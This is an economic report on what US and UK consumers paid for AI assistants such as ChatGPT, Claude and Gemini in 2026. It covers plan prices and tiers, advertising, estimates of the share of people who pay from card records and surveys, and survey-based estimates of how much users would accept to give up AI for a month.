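# What consumers pay for AI assistants, and whether the spending reflects measurable value

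## What is sold, at what price, and what is meant by value

AI assistants are programs that follow instructions in ordinary language to answer questions, write text and computer code, make images and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, according to the company's announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Its main American rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three companies offer a free tier and sell better versions by monthly subscription.

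Only about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to bank data cited in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). People who decline a subscription can still use the free tier, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean they place little value on the assistants. Subscribers are paying for the difference between the free and paid versions, which companies have changed several times in 2026 alone.

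### What a subscriber gets beyond the free tier

The oldest selling point of a subscription is more use of the assistant. Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT at OpenAI, says the company started selling subscriptions because computing power was scarce after the launch, not to make money. A paywall helped OpenAI keep up with demand while giving deeper access to people willing to pay. Pam Dean, one of the subscribers Michigan Public interviewed, remembers reaching the free version's limit in the middle of a task.

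Higher usage limits are mostly no longer a reason to pay for plain conversation with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's October 2026 help page *What is ChatGPT Go?*, free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest plan, both get unlimited everyday text chats. Go adds more images, file uploads and data analysis, and a longer memory. Google and Anthropic still ration use directly. Google's *Get more out of Gemini* lists AI Plus with twice the free tier's usage limits and AI Pro with four times. The two versions of AI Ultra have five and twenty times the limits of AI Pro. Anthropic has both a five-hour cap and a weekly cap. Its Max plan has five times the allowance of its Pro plan. Ultra has ten times the weekly allowance, and no five-hour cap for verified accounts.

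Subscribers also get stronger models, but $20 a month no longer buys unrestricted access to the best one at any of the three companies. Anthropic's free users get its Sonnet and Haiku models, and the Pro plan adds the more capable Opus. Pro subscribers pay extra for Fable, its top public model, based on how much they use it, while Max and Ultra subscribers can use half of their weekly allowance on it. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Pro only with business accounts and the plans that start at $100. Subscribers to its $20 plan get GPT-6 Astra, the model underneath it, only in ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex. In the Gemini app, Google limits its top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to AI Ultra subscribers, but AI Pro subscribers can use it through Google Search.

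Until recently, agents were a clearer dividing line between free and paid plans. An agent acts on websites and other software instead of only replying, so it can fill a basket or book a table. Anthropic still reserves most of these features for paying users. Free users cannot give Claude a task to finish on its own or on a schedule, nor can they use its coding tool or browser extension. In November 2026, Google opened Gemini's task mode, previously part of a $19.99 plan, to free users in six countries (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). The agent can shop, telephone businesses and manage a user's day, according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*. Turley told Michigan Public that ChatGPT's eventual successor, an assistant that would look for ways to help while its user is away from the screen, might cost so much to run that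 it has to remain limited to paying users.

Google's plans also include services that have little to do with an assistant. AI Pro comes with 5 terabytes of storage, a YouTube subscription that removes ads from most videos, and a smart-home service. A count of AI subscribers based on plans may well include people who pay $19.99 mainly to store photographs.

### Prices in late 2026

The prices below are for the United States, per month and before tax. Google's prices come from its own list. An OpenAI help page lists ChatGPT Plus at $20, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* covers the more expensive plans. The $8 price for ChatGPT Go dates from OpenAI's January 2026 announcement, and CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* later listed the same price. Anthropic charges $20 for Claude Pro, or less with annual billing. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* and EconoTimes'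 *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) cover its larger plans.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier | $0, may carry ads | $0 | $0 |
| Entry plan | Go: $8, may carry ads | none | AI Plus: $4.99 |
| Standard plan | Plus: $20 | Pro: $20 | AI Pro: $19.99 |
| Heavy use | Pro: $100, $200 or $500 | Max: $100; Ultra: $200 | AI Ultra: $99.99 or $199.99 |

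The names are a trap. "Pro" is the $20 plan at Anthropic and Google, and at OpenAI it starts at $100.

Above $20, the companies price their plans differently. Anthropic charges the same per unit of weekly allowance on every paid plan, so a plan that costs five or ten times as much allows five or ten times the use. Google gives a bulk discount, and the $199.99 version of AI Ultra costs ten times as much as AI Pro but has twenty times the limits. OpenAI sells speed with its $500 plan, the only Pro plan with the "Ultrafast" setting, which uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate.

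What a subscription includes can also change while its price stays the same. In autumn 2026 OpenAI reduced the amount of use included in its $200 plan without changing the price, saying its models had become more efficient. Google launched AI Plus in the US at $7.99 and has since lowered the price to $4.99, but it also removed the stronger Pro models from the plan from 13 November, according to Bhatia (2026) in *Google's $5 AI plan is getting a major downgrade starting November 13*. Comparing subscription prices across 2026 therefore partly means comparing different products.

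### Where advertising has entered

The newest thing consumers can pay for is freedom from ads. ChatGPT began showing ads on 9 February 2026 (MacRumors, 2026), and by October they had reached 89 countries. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the free tier and on Go, but not on Plus, Pro or business accounts, or for users the company identifies as under 18. A Go subscriber can therefore pay $8 a month and still see ads. When it began testing ads, OpenAI also let free users turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

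Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine. In October 2026 it extended them to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The Gemini app seems to have no ads so far, but that may change, because Google is recruiting an engineering director to develop them (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. The research firm Forrester doubts that the promise will last, because it expects rising costs to push every provider towards advertising eventually.

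Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) polled 409 users of AI assistants and similar tools in the US, Britain and Canada. Of these, 83% said they would keep using free tiers with ads, and Forrester reported that 6% would switch to a paid tier to avoid them. The sample came from Forrester's own online panel and was not weighted. The poll closed on the day ads reached ChatGPT, so most respondents were guessing how they would react to ads they had not yet seen there.

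### The measures of value

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay for a product. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give up a product they have. The two amounts can differ because income limits WTP but not WTA, and because people often ask more for a thing they own than they would have offered for it.

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyer or user, minus the price. When a product is free, its whole value is surplus, and none of it appears in sales figures.

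Researchers estimate these sums in two broad ways. They can infer value from answers to hypothetical questions, such as Forrester's, which is called stated preference, or from real purchases, which is called revealed preference. Purchases involve real money, but they cover only the choices the market offered.

Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour of work. It can be measured without knowing whether anyone enjoyed the work or was paid more for it.

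The rest of this report relies mainly on incremental value, which is what the paid version is worth to a user beyond the free version or a rival service. It is easy to confuse with WTP for having an assistant at all, because a survey question about "paying for ChatGPT" can mean either. A respondent might be willing to pay $62 a month for the paid version if the alternative were no assistant, but only $12 if the alternative were the free tier.

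### Two users and a $20 plan

Suppose this respondent values the free tier at $50 a month. A second user, who gets more out of the product, values the free tier at $100 and the paid version at $125. The company charges $20 for the paid version.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the free tier | $50 | $100 |
| Value of the paid version | $62 | $125 |
| Incremental value | $12 | $25 |
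| Surplus on the free tier | $50 | $100 |
| Surplus after paying $20 | $42 | $105 |

Each user compares the bottom two rows. The first would lose $8 a month by subscribing, so she stays on the free tier. The second would gain $5 a month, so he subscribes. In general, a person subscribes when the incremental value of the paid version over the free one exceeds its price.

When a user declines a $20 upgrade, her decision shows only that the upgrade is worth less than $20 to her. She could value the free tier at $500 and the paid version at $512, and she would still decline because the upgrade adds only $12 of value. A low rate of payment therefore does not show that people think AI is worth little, since the free tier may be so good that few people need more.

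His $20 payment also shows only that he expected at least $20 of incremental value, not how much more he expected. He would have $100 of his $105 surplus without the subscription. He had to estimate the incremental value, because people subscribe before they know how much they will use the service. Some never compare the paid version with the free one. Jim Arnold, another of Michigan Public's interviewees, uses ChatGPT as a Spanish tutor and had never tried the free version. When he wondered whether paying was worthwhile, he asked ChatGPT, which advised him to continue paying.

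The example also shows why revenue and welfare can move in opposite directions. Suppose the company improves the free tier, as Google did with its agent, and the second user now values it at $110. The paid version's incremental value to him falls to $15, so he cancels. The company loses $20 a month, but his surplus rises from $105 to $110. A rival's free tier worth $110 to him would have the same effect, so the paid version has to be compared with the best alternative anywhere. Now suppose instead that the company puts ads in the free tier, and the first user dislikes them enough to value it at $41 instead of $50. The paid version is unchanged, but it is now worth $21 more to her than the free one, so she subscribes. The company gains a subscriber and $20 a month, while her surplus falls from $50 to $42.

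### Paying, missing, producing and being better off

Discussions of whether AI is "worth it" tend to mix up four questions that each need their own evidence: whether people pay for it, whether they would miss it, whether it makes them more productive, and whether it leaves them better off.

Bank records and company accounts can show whether people pay for an AI assistant, but not whether people would miss it, since almost all the users who might miss it are on the free tier. To find that out, researchers have to ask how much money someone would want in exchange for going without it, which is their willingness to accept (WTA). The first user above, who does not appear in bank records, would want at least $50 a month.

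Productivity measures output at work, but much of what people do with AI assistants is not part of their jobs. Kirby Plessas told Michigan Public that the help she gets from ChatGPT and Gemini justifies the $40 a month she pays for both. Outside her job, she uses them to plan family parties and tweak cocktail recipes, and she once used a chatbot to diagnose the motherboard of a broken wine cooler. These uses may well make her better off without changing her output per hour at work.

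Measures of value can also overstate how much a user gains. A freelance translator who works twice as fast may find that clients now pay half as much per page, so productivity doubles but income stays the same. A student might demand a large sum to give up an assistant only because the rest of the class has one, and might still prefer that nobody had it.

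## How many people pay, and how much

Payment records from 2026 suggest that between 2% and 4.5% of Americans pay for AI. In surveys of AI users, a quarter or more say they pay. Part of the difference arises because the surveys leave out everyone who doesn't use AI, but the rest is harder to explain.

The largest payment study, *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), used credit and debit card records. It found that 2.9% of US consumers paid for at least one product from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI (the maker of Grok) in April 2026. Two banks have counted payers among their own customers. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found about 3% of households paying, and PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) found 2.0%. The highest figure is from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026)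 reports that 4.5% of US consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August. It used data from YipitData, which tracks consumer spending.

The survey figures are several times higher. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 AI users in March 2026 and found that 487 (25.5%) were paid subscribers. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) found in June that 32% of ChatGPT users had a paid plan.

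| Source | Month (2026) | Share of whom | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNC | March | the bank's households | 2.0% |
| Egan and colleagues | April | consumers in card records | 2.9% |
| Bank of America Institute | February | the bank's households | about 3% |
| Moore | August | consumers in a spending panel | 4.5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | March | AI users in an online sample | 25.5% |
| Zou | June | ChatGPT users in an online sample | 32% |

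### How the card study works

Egan and colleagues had records from the payments company Fiserv of 114 billion transactions by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. Each record has a date, an amount, a description that identifies the business, and anonymous codes for the card and its owner. The researchers can use these codes to follow the same person from month to month, and they also know each person's age, income and region.

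Such data can miss AI payments because people own several cards. Someone who buys groceries with a card in the records but pays OpenAI with a card outside them will appear not to pay for AI. To reduce this problem, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, a sign that the records include that person's main card. This left 82 million consumers, and the 2.9% is a share of that smaller group.

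The filter can miss people who make 20 purchases on one card and keep all their subscriptions on another. It also removes people who seldom use cards. If they buy fewer subscriptions than other people, removing them raises the share.

The study leaves out free users and accounts that employers pay for. Of the four companies, OpenAI had by far the most customers, with 2.4% of consumers paying for one of its products, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic. Two of the four researchers, Vincent Yao and Mark Egan, sit unpaid on Fiserv's advisory council, and Yao is also a paid consultant to the company. Yao says Fiserv did not direct the research.

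### Why the payment records disagree

Egan and colleagues describe their 2.9% as in line with the banks' estimates, but its closeness to Bank of America's 3% is partly luck, because one figure counts households and the other counts individuals. A household counts as paying if anyone in it pays, so the share of households should normally be higher. If 2.9% of adults paid and each lived with one adult who didn't, 5.8% of households would be paying.

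Bank of America Institute also defines AI services broadly, including tools inside other applications. In February 2026 its number of paying households was 38% above the 2024 average. If the bank's customer base stayed about the same size, roughly 2.2% of households were already paying in 2024. PNC's chart shows 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.8% and 2.0%, apparently for March of each year from 2023 to 2026, so its share was well under 1% throughout 2024. The gap is probably due to Bank of America counting products that PNC didn't.

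YipitData's 4.5% is higher than the card study's figure mainly because it is later. A year earlier, 2.1% of consumers in the same panel were paying, according to the Chinese journalist 赵 in *a16z深度报告*. If the share grew steadily between those two points, it would have been about 3.5% in April 2026, when the card study ends. The later date therefore accounts for one percentage point of the 1.6-point difference.

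The type of record may explain some of the remainder. YipitData's panel uses electronic receipts, which can name an app when the card statement names only the app store. Google also moved some existing paying customers onto its AI plan without their choosing it, which Moore notes inflated its subscriber numbers.

### From a quarter of users to 3% of adults

To compare the surveys with the payment records, both have to refer to the same population. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a national estimate by Bick, Blandin and Deming that 56% of American adults were using generative AI in late 2025. If a quarter of them had a paid subscription, the share of all adults would be:

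25% × 56% = 14%

Among the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64, that is about 29 million people, and 3% is only about 6 million.

The result depends on who counts as a user. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 Americans found that 49% had ever used a chatbot, according to *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026). If a quarter of them pay, the paying share is 12%. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) gives a technology trade association's much higher adoption figure of 75%, which would raise the paying share to 19%. But people who once tried a chatbot are surely less likely to subscribe than the regular users in the Stanford sample. None of these adoption figures brings the survey estimates close to 3%.

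**Employer and school accounts** explain a modest part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that a quarter of their respondents had "access to" a paid subscription, which could include an account from work. Zou found that 25% of ChatGPT users paid for their own plan and 7% had one through work or school, so employers and schools provided a little over a fifth of the paid ChatGPT plans. That share was about a third for Claude and Gemini and more than 70% for Microsoft's Copilot. Excluding a fifth to a third of paid plans lowers the 14% to between about 9% and 11%.

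Shared accounts have a similar effect. Two partners who use one ChatGPT login may both tell a survey that they have a subscription, but the charge appears on only one card. Bank of America Institute suggests that some young users' parents pay for their subscriptions. Sharing alone would explain the gap between 11% and 3% only if almost four adults shared each subscription.

App-store billing hides payments from researchers who search card records for the names of AI companies. A person who subscribes inside an iPhone app usually pays Apple, so the card statement names Apple. Annual plans can also be missing from a monthly count, because the customer pays only once a year. For app-store billing alone to explain the gap between 11% and 3%, app stores would have to handle nearly three quarters of personal subscriptions.

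Nikhil Datta, Peter John Lambert and Patrick Schneider used bank and card transactions to estimate that about one in twenty UK adults pay for AI (University of Warwick, *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year*, 2026). Their figure includes an estimate of app-store purchases but leaves out licences that employers pay for directly. The UK may differ from the United States, but the figure suggests that counting app stores raises the share by a few percentage points at most, not to 11%.

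Bundles can distort the count in both directions. Google counts a person who buys AI Pro for the storage as an AI subscriber, but she may not think of herself as one when she answers a survey. Bundles can't be the main explanation for the gap, though, because it is just as large for ChatGPT, which doesn't come with storage or YouTube. In Zou's sample, 86% of AI users had used ChatGPT in the past month, and 25% of those paid for it themselves. If 56% of adults use AI, about 12% of adults would be paying OpenAI out of their own pockets, compared with 2.4% in the card records.

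That comparison already leaves out employer accounts, so much of the remaining difference probably comes from who answers online surveys. Zou recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that the Stanford researchers also used Prolific. They set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but a sample can match the country on all three and still contain too many people who are keen on software.

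Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that people who opt into online surveys may be more digitally engaged than the public. They argue that this is a smaller problem in their study because they survey only AI users and take the adoption rate from elsewhere. This helps with the number of users, but not with the share who pay. The AI users who opt in may still be more enthusiastic than other users, and enthusiasts are more likely to subscribe.

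Zou's sample shows signs of this enthusiasm: 34% had used Claude in the past month, and ChatGPT had only 2.5 times as many users as Claude. In the traffic data Moore reports, ChatGPT had six times as many web visits as Claude and 14 times as many monthly users on phones. The two sources use different measures and cover different populations, but the gap is large. Zou weighted the sample by age and education, and found that adding industry hardly changed the main results. The weights don't include interest in AI, so they can't correct for it.

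Together, these causes could explain the gap between 11% and 3% without any of them being extreme. For example, if app stores handle 30% of personal subscriptions and each paid account has an average of 1.3 adult users, the survey respondents would need to be about twice as likely to pay as other AI users. These numbers are illustrative, but each is plausible.

Probably about 5% of American adults paid for an AI assistant with their own money in the second half of 2026. This estimate is close to the YipitData figure and the British estimate, and it allows for some payments that the card study missed. If so, roughly one AI user in eleven paid, rather than one in four.

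### How quickly the number is growing

The number of payers has roughly doubled each year in most of the records. The share of PNC customers who pay rose from 0.8% to 2.0% in the year to March 2026, an increase of about 150%. Total spending by PNC customers on AI subscriptions rose 155%, so nearly all the extra money came from new payers rather than from existing ones spending more. Growth was faster the previous summer, reaching 205% in August 2025.

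The share in YipitData's data also more than doubled in a year. In Britain, according to the University of Warwick, subscriber numbers have been doubling annually, and more adults now take out new subscriptions to AI than to services such as Netflix and Spotify, though streaming services have been signing up customers for much longer. Illingworth reports that about 25% of American households in PNC's data pay for streaming. Starting from 2%, AI would need to keep doubling annually for between three and four more years to reach that level.

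### What payers spend

The median paying household in Bank of America's data spent $20 on AI in February 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier. Around 60% of paying households spent $20 or less a month, and 7% spent more than $100. The share spending between $21 and $40 has grown by half since 2024. Bank of America Institute presents this as a move towards higher spending, but a household can reach that band just by paying sales tax on a $20 plan or by adding a second cheap subscription.

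Egan and colleagues found that nearly all payers had basic plans costing $30 or less. This is compatible with the bank's finding that 7% of households spend more than $100, because the bank adds up a household's spending on all kinds of AI services. According to 赵, 7.3% of Claude's paying consumers had the Max plan, which starts at $100, while 1.3% of Google's and 1.1% of ChatGPT's had a comparable plan. ChatGPT has about three times as many paying consumers in the US as either rival, so only about one in forty subscriptions across the three services is for one of these plans.

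The top 1% of consumers who pay for AI spent an average of $903 each in August 2026, 80% more than 18 months earlier, according to PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026). The median payer in the same data spent $25, and that amount has barely grown, according to 凤凰网's *95%的人不愿为AI付费，1%的超级玩家养活AI圈* (2026).

The top 1% of payers accounted for 19.5% of all spending and the bottom half for 16.6%. Since the top 1% spent an average of $903 each, the average across all payers is $903 × 1% ÷ 19.5%, or about $46.

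| Group of payers | Share of spending | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19.5% | $903 |
| Next 49% | 63.9% | about $60 |
| Bottom half | 16.6% | about $15 |
| All payers | 100% | about $46 |

The average is almost twice the median, so multiplying the number of subscribers by average spending says little about a typical subscriber's budget.

The $903 also covers more than chatbots. The heaviest spenders buy automation tools such as n8n and Manus, and design and video tools such as Figma and HeyGen. PYMNTS compares their spending to business software budgets, and some of them may well be running businesses on personal cards. Only 13% of all payers pay for a second AI product.

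Consumer subscriptions brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the beginning of 2026, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, gets about 20% of its revenue from consumers.

### Who pays

People who pay tend to be younger and richer than those who don't. In the card study, people earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning less than $50,000, a smaller gap than one might expect for an optional $20 expense. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

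Most of the age gap seems to exist because fewer older people use AI. Those who do appear to be nearly as willing to subscribe as younger users. Among the AI users Zou surveyed, about 35% of those under 55 had a paid plan, compared with about 30% of those aged 55 or over. That difference is far narrower than the one in the card records, though the older group was small and the figures include plans from work.

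Age differences are widening in some of the spending data. Among Bank of America households that pay for AI, median spending by Generation Z (born after 1995) was about 54% above its 2024 average in February 2026 and still rising. Generation X (born between 1965 and 1977) was up 42% but had been flat for a year. More recently, Generation Z's spending on reading and information subscriptions, a broader category that includes AI, rose 61% in the year to July, according to Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026).

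Income differences may be narrowing. Median AI spending grew more than twice as fast among Bank of America households earning $75,000 to $125,000 as among those earning more. The British data track new subscribers directly. Early subscribers earned 70% more than the average worker, while recent ones earn 30% more. Men outnumbered women three to one among early subscribers, but by only 1.2 to one among those who joined in 2026.

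In Britain, the share of people who pay for AI varies more by occupation than by income. Subscribing is nearly twice as common in the highest-earning fifth of adults as in the lowest, but 16% of people in office-based jobs such as academia and IT pay for an AI tool themselves, compared with 2.5% of nurses and midwives. Datta takes this as a sign that people buy AI partly to help them at work.

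## What people would accept to give up AI for a month

Roughly ten in eleven AI users pay nothing, so purchases can't show what the tools are worth to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead estimated users' willingness to accept (WTA) through surveys in July 2025 and March 2026. The March survey, which also produced the 25.5% share of payers, collected 1,908 answers on how much users would want in return for giving up AI for a month. The mean was $124.50, about six times the price of a standard subscription, and the median was $11.48, a little over half that price.

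### One offer for each person

The researchers excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI or had never used it. People who had used it only once or twice made up 15.4% of the March sample, occasional users 40.7%, and regular users 44%.

Each respondent said whether they would accept a single offer of money to go without AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini for a month, starting the next morning. The amount was drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and the only possible answers were yes and no. This is the simplest form of a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between described options.

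Few people have thought about what they would charge to stop using ChatGPT, so a yes-or-no question is easier to answer than an open one. But each answer provides little information, because someone who refuses $50 might hold out for $51 or $5,000. The researchers can learn about value only by comparing groups of about 270 people who saw different offers.

Some respondents may have misread the question. In the body of the paper it refers to "all AI tools", but the questionnaire has "any AI tool", which a hurried reader could take to mean just one. People would accept less money to give up only ChatGPT, because they could still use Gemini for free. If some respondents read the question that way, the survey understates what AI is worth to them.

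### Turning yes and no into dollars

To get from the answers to a valuation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit curve, a standard way of modelling yes-or-no outcomes:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p)

The function Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. The constant α reflects how willing people are in general to give up AI, and the slope β reflects how strongly they respond to the amount offered. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, going from $10 to $20 changes x by the same amount as going from $100 to $200.

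The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. Λ equals one half when the expression inside it is zero, so:

median WTA = e^(−α/β)

The mean takes more work. At every dollar amount from $0 to $500, the researchers take the share of people who would still refuse, and they add these shares up:

mean WTA = area under the refusal curve from $0 to $500

This gives an average because a person who values AI at $30 a month refuses every offer below $30, and so adds thirty dollars' worth of refusals to the area. The total for the country is then:

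annual consumer surplus = mean WTA × number of users × 12

The reported median, mean and $500 limit fit together only if β is about 0.41. A slope of that size also agrees with the paper's regressions, in which doubling the offer raised the chance of acceptance by only about six percentage points. With β at 0.41 and the median at $11.48, the curve implies these shares:

| Offer for one month without AI | Share of users who would refuse |
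|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

More than a quarter of users would accept $1 to give up every AI tool for a month, while more than one in six would turn down $500.

### The average user and the typical user

Half of all users would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less. This median describes the typical user, and it hardly changes whether the keenest users want $600 or $6,000. But multiplying it by the number of users doesn't give the total value, because the median doesn't reflect how much the keenest users would lose. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, provided that the large valuations are real.

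Those large valuations make up most of the mean. The formula counts everyone who would refuse $500 as valuing AI at exactly $500. If 17.5% of users would refuse, as the curve implies, they contribute 17.5% × $500, or about $88 of the $124.50 mean. The other 82.5% contribute about $37.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of people in the survey refused the top offer, 5.5 percentage points less than the curve implies. If the additional 5.5% implied by the curve would accept between $200 and $500, the mean falls by at most $17 and stays above $100.

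### How much depends on the $500 limit

The researchers had to cap valuations because the average valuation is the area under the curve, which has no finite limit when the slope is below 1. At high prices, doubling the offer reduces the share who refuse by only about a quarter. The range from $1,000 to $2,000 is twice as wide as the range from $500 to $1,000, and the curve there is about three-quarters as high, so it adds roughly one and a half times as much area. The next doubling adds even more.

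The cap therefore helps to set the result. The table below uses the same curve with different limits.

| Highest valuation counted | Mean per user per month | US total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $11 | $15 billion |
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (used in the study) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |
| $2,000 | $322 | $446 billion |

No respondent saw an offer above $500, so the last two rows extend the curve beyond the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, since some people would presumably want more than $500. That is true if everyone who refused $500 values AI that highly. Some may have refused because they disliked the trade or doubted the offer was real, and the method still counts each of them as valuing AI at $500.

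Careless answers also push the mean up. A person who picks yes or no at random refuses half the time whatever the offer, so on average they count as valuing AI at $250 a month. If one respondent in twenty did this, they would account for about $12.50 of the mean. In the survey, 99.7% of respondents passed an explicit attention check, and nobody claimed to use an invented AI service in the list of products. These checks catch people who don't read the questions, but they can't catch someone who reads a question about $200 and answers it without much thought.

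### From $116 billion to $183 billion

For 2025 the mean was $98 and the median $3.39. The national totals combine the means with the estimates of AI adoption by Bick, Blandin and Deming:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

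The totals are too low because they leave out users aged 65 and over. The growth between them, 48% in eight months, is probably too high. For July 2025 the researchers used February's adoption rate of 48%, but by August the rate was 55%. Using 55% for July gives 113 million users and a surplus of $133 billion, which reduces growth to March to 29%. Nearly all of the remaining growth comes from higher valuations per user, because the number of users barely changed.

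The starting point for those valuations is uncertain as well. The results table gives a 2025 median of $3.39, but the text also gives $2.27, so the median either tripled or rose fivefold. The date of the $98 mean is unclear too. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, or about $98 a month for each of 82 million users. In a set of slides, Collis dates the $98 to a survey at the end of 2024. If that is right, the 27% rise in the mean took about 15 months instead of eight. An earlier survey of 502 people, in December 2024, produced a median of only $0.52. The figures all show that the typical user's valuation has risen from almost nothing, but they are too inconsistent to show how fast.

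The latest survey, from July 2026, put the annual surplus at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier but only 6% more than in March. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the average valuation per user fell slightly between March and July, so all of the increase since March came from new users. At $124.50 per user per month, a surplus of $183 billion a year would require 122 million users, or more at a lower valuation. The average could have fallen even if existing users value AI as much as before, because people who started using it this year may use it less than earlier adopters.

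### Why subscribers want little more than other users

In the March survey, having a paid subscription added only $2.90 to the median amount people would accept to give up AI for a month, even though a subscriber might pay $20 a month. Using AI regularly rather than infrequently added $36.90, more than any other characteristic, and using it at work added $9.10. Men's valuations were $9.40 higher than women's, and Asian respondents' were $19.40 higher than white respondents'.

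Part of the explanation is that each of these figures compares people who are alike in the other respects the researchers measured, including how often they use AI. Subscribers tend to be heavy users, and the regression attributes the value of heavy use to frequency rather than to the subscription. The $2.90 is the remaining difference between a subscriber and a free user who uses AI just as often.

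The subscription fee also affects WTA. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that someone who gives up a product no longer has to buy it, so WTA measures the product's value minus its price. The second user from the earlier example values the free tier at $100 and the paid version at $125. He would want $100 to give up AI as a free user and $105 as a subscriber, since giving it up would save him the $20 fee. The difference is only $5, although the paid version is worth $25 more to him than the free one. By the same reasoning, a $2.90 difference would mean that the paid version is worth about $23 a month more than the free tier to a typical $20 subscriber.

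That figure is only a rough guide, because the question didn't mention the subscription fee. Some subscribers may have forgotten that they would save the fee. Others wouldn't have saved anything, because their employer paid but they were still instructed to count themselves as subscribers.

Still, the difference would be small if most of the value of AI is already available for free. It also means that whether people pay is a poor indicator of how much they benefit. Younger people were more likely to pay in the card records that Egan and colleagues studied, but valuations in the Stanford survey rose by about $6 for each standard deviation of age. High earners are more likely to pay, but income made no significant difference to valuations among people with similar habits. Valuations also did not differ significantly by which assistant people used or how many they used.

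Valuations were higher among people who used AI for technical help, finding information, practical guidance or self-expression. Using it for writing, which 54% of respondents listed as a use, had no significant effect.

### Selling price and buying price

People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to have it. The $124.50 that users would accept to give up AI for a month therefore doesn't show that AI companies could charge six times the price of a $20 subscription. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, citing a 2002 review of the evidence by Horowitz and McConnell.

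Income limits how much people are willing to pay. People also tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, and someone who isn't sure what a month without AI would be like may ask for extra money to be safe.

The gap should be widest for things that are hard to replace. A person who loses one brand of coffee can buy another, so a small payment makes up for the loss. Survey respondents were asked about giving up every AI tool at once, which would leave them no close substitute. But a person deciding whether to buy ChatGPT Plus can use the free tier or several free rivals instead.

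The researchers used WTA because their respondents already have AI, and for a good that people already have, WTA is the appropriate measure of what they would lose. It can show how much worse off users would be if AI disappeared, but it doesn't help predict what they would pay if the companies closed their free tiers. If WTP were a third of WTA, a ratio used here only as an illustration, the average user would pay about $41 a month to keep all AI tools, and the annual total would be $57 billion.

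The length of the break also affects how much people would accept. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to go without AI for a year, since they can postpone some tasks for a month but not for twelve. But the total could also be less than twelve times the monthly sum. The survey offered a break that started the next morning, which left no time to prepare. Over a year, people could relearn old methods or find other help, so they might accept less for the later months than for the first.

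Respondents may also have wanted compensation for falling behind others, since each imagined giving up AI alone and nearly half used it for work. If so, adding up their answers overstates what they would collectively lose if AI disappeared for everyone at once.

### Whether people would really take the money

Nobody in the survey received a payment or lost access to anything. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would do with money and what they do when the money is real.

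This bias could work in both directions here. Some people who turned down an imaginary $500 might accept real cash, and some who agreed to an imaginary $1 might refuse if they actually had to lose access to ChatGPT. The survey would then record too many refusals of high offers and too many acceptances of low ones, producing a flat curve like the one the researchers found. The mean would be too high and the median too low. But the curve would also be flat if people's valuations really do vary that much, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

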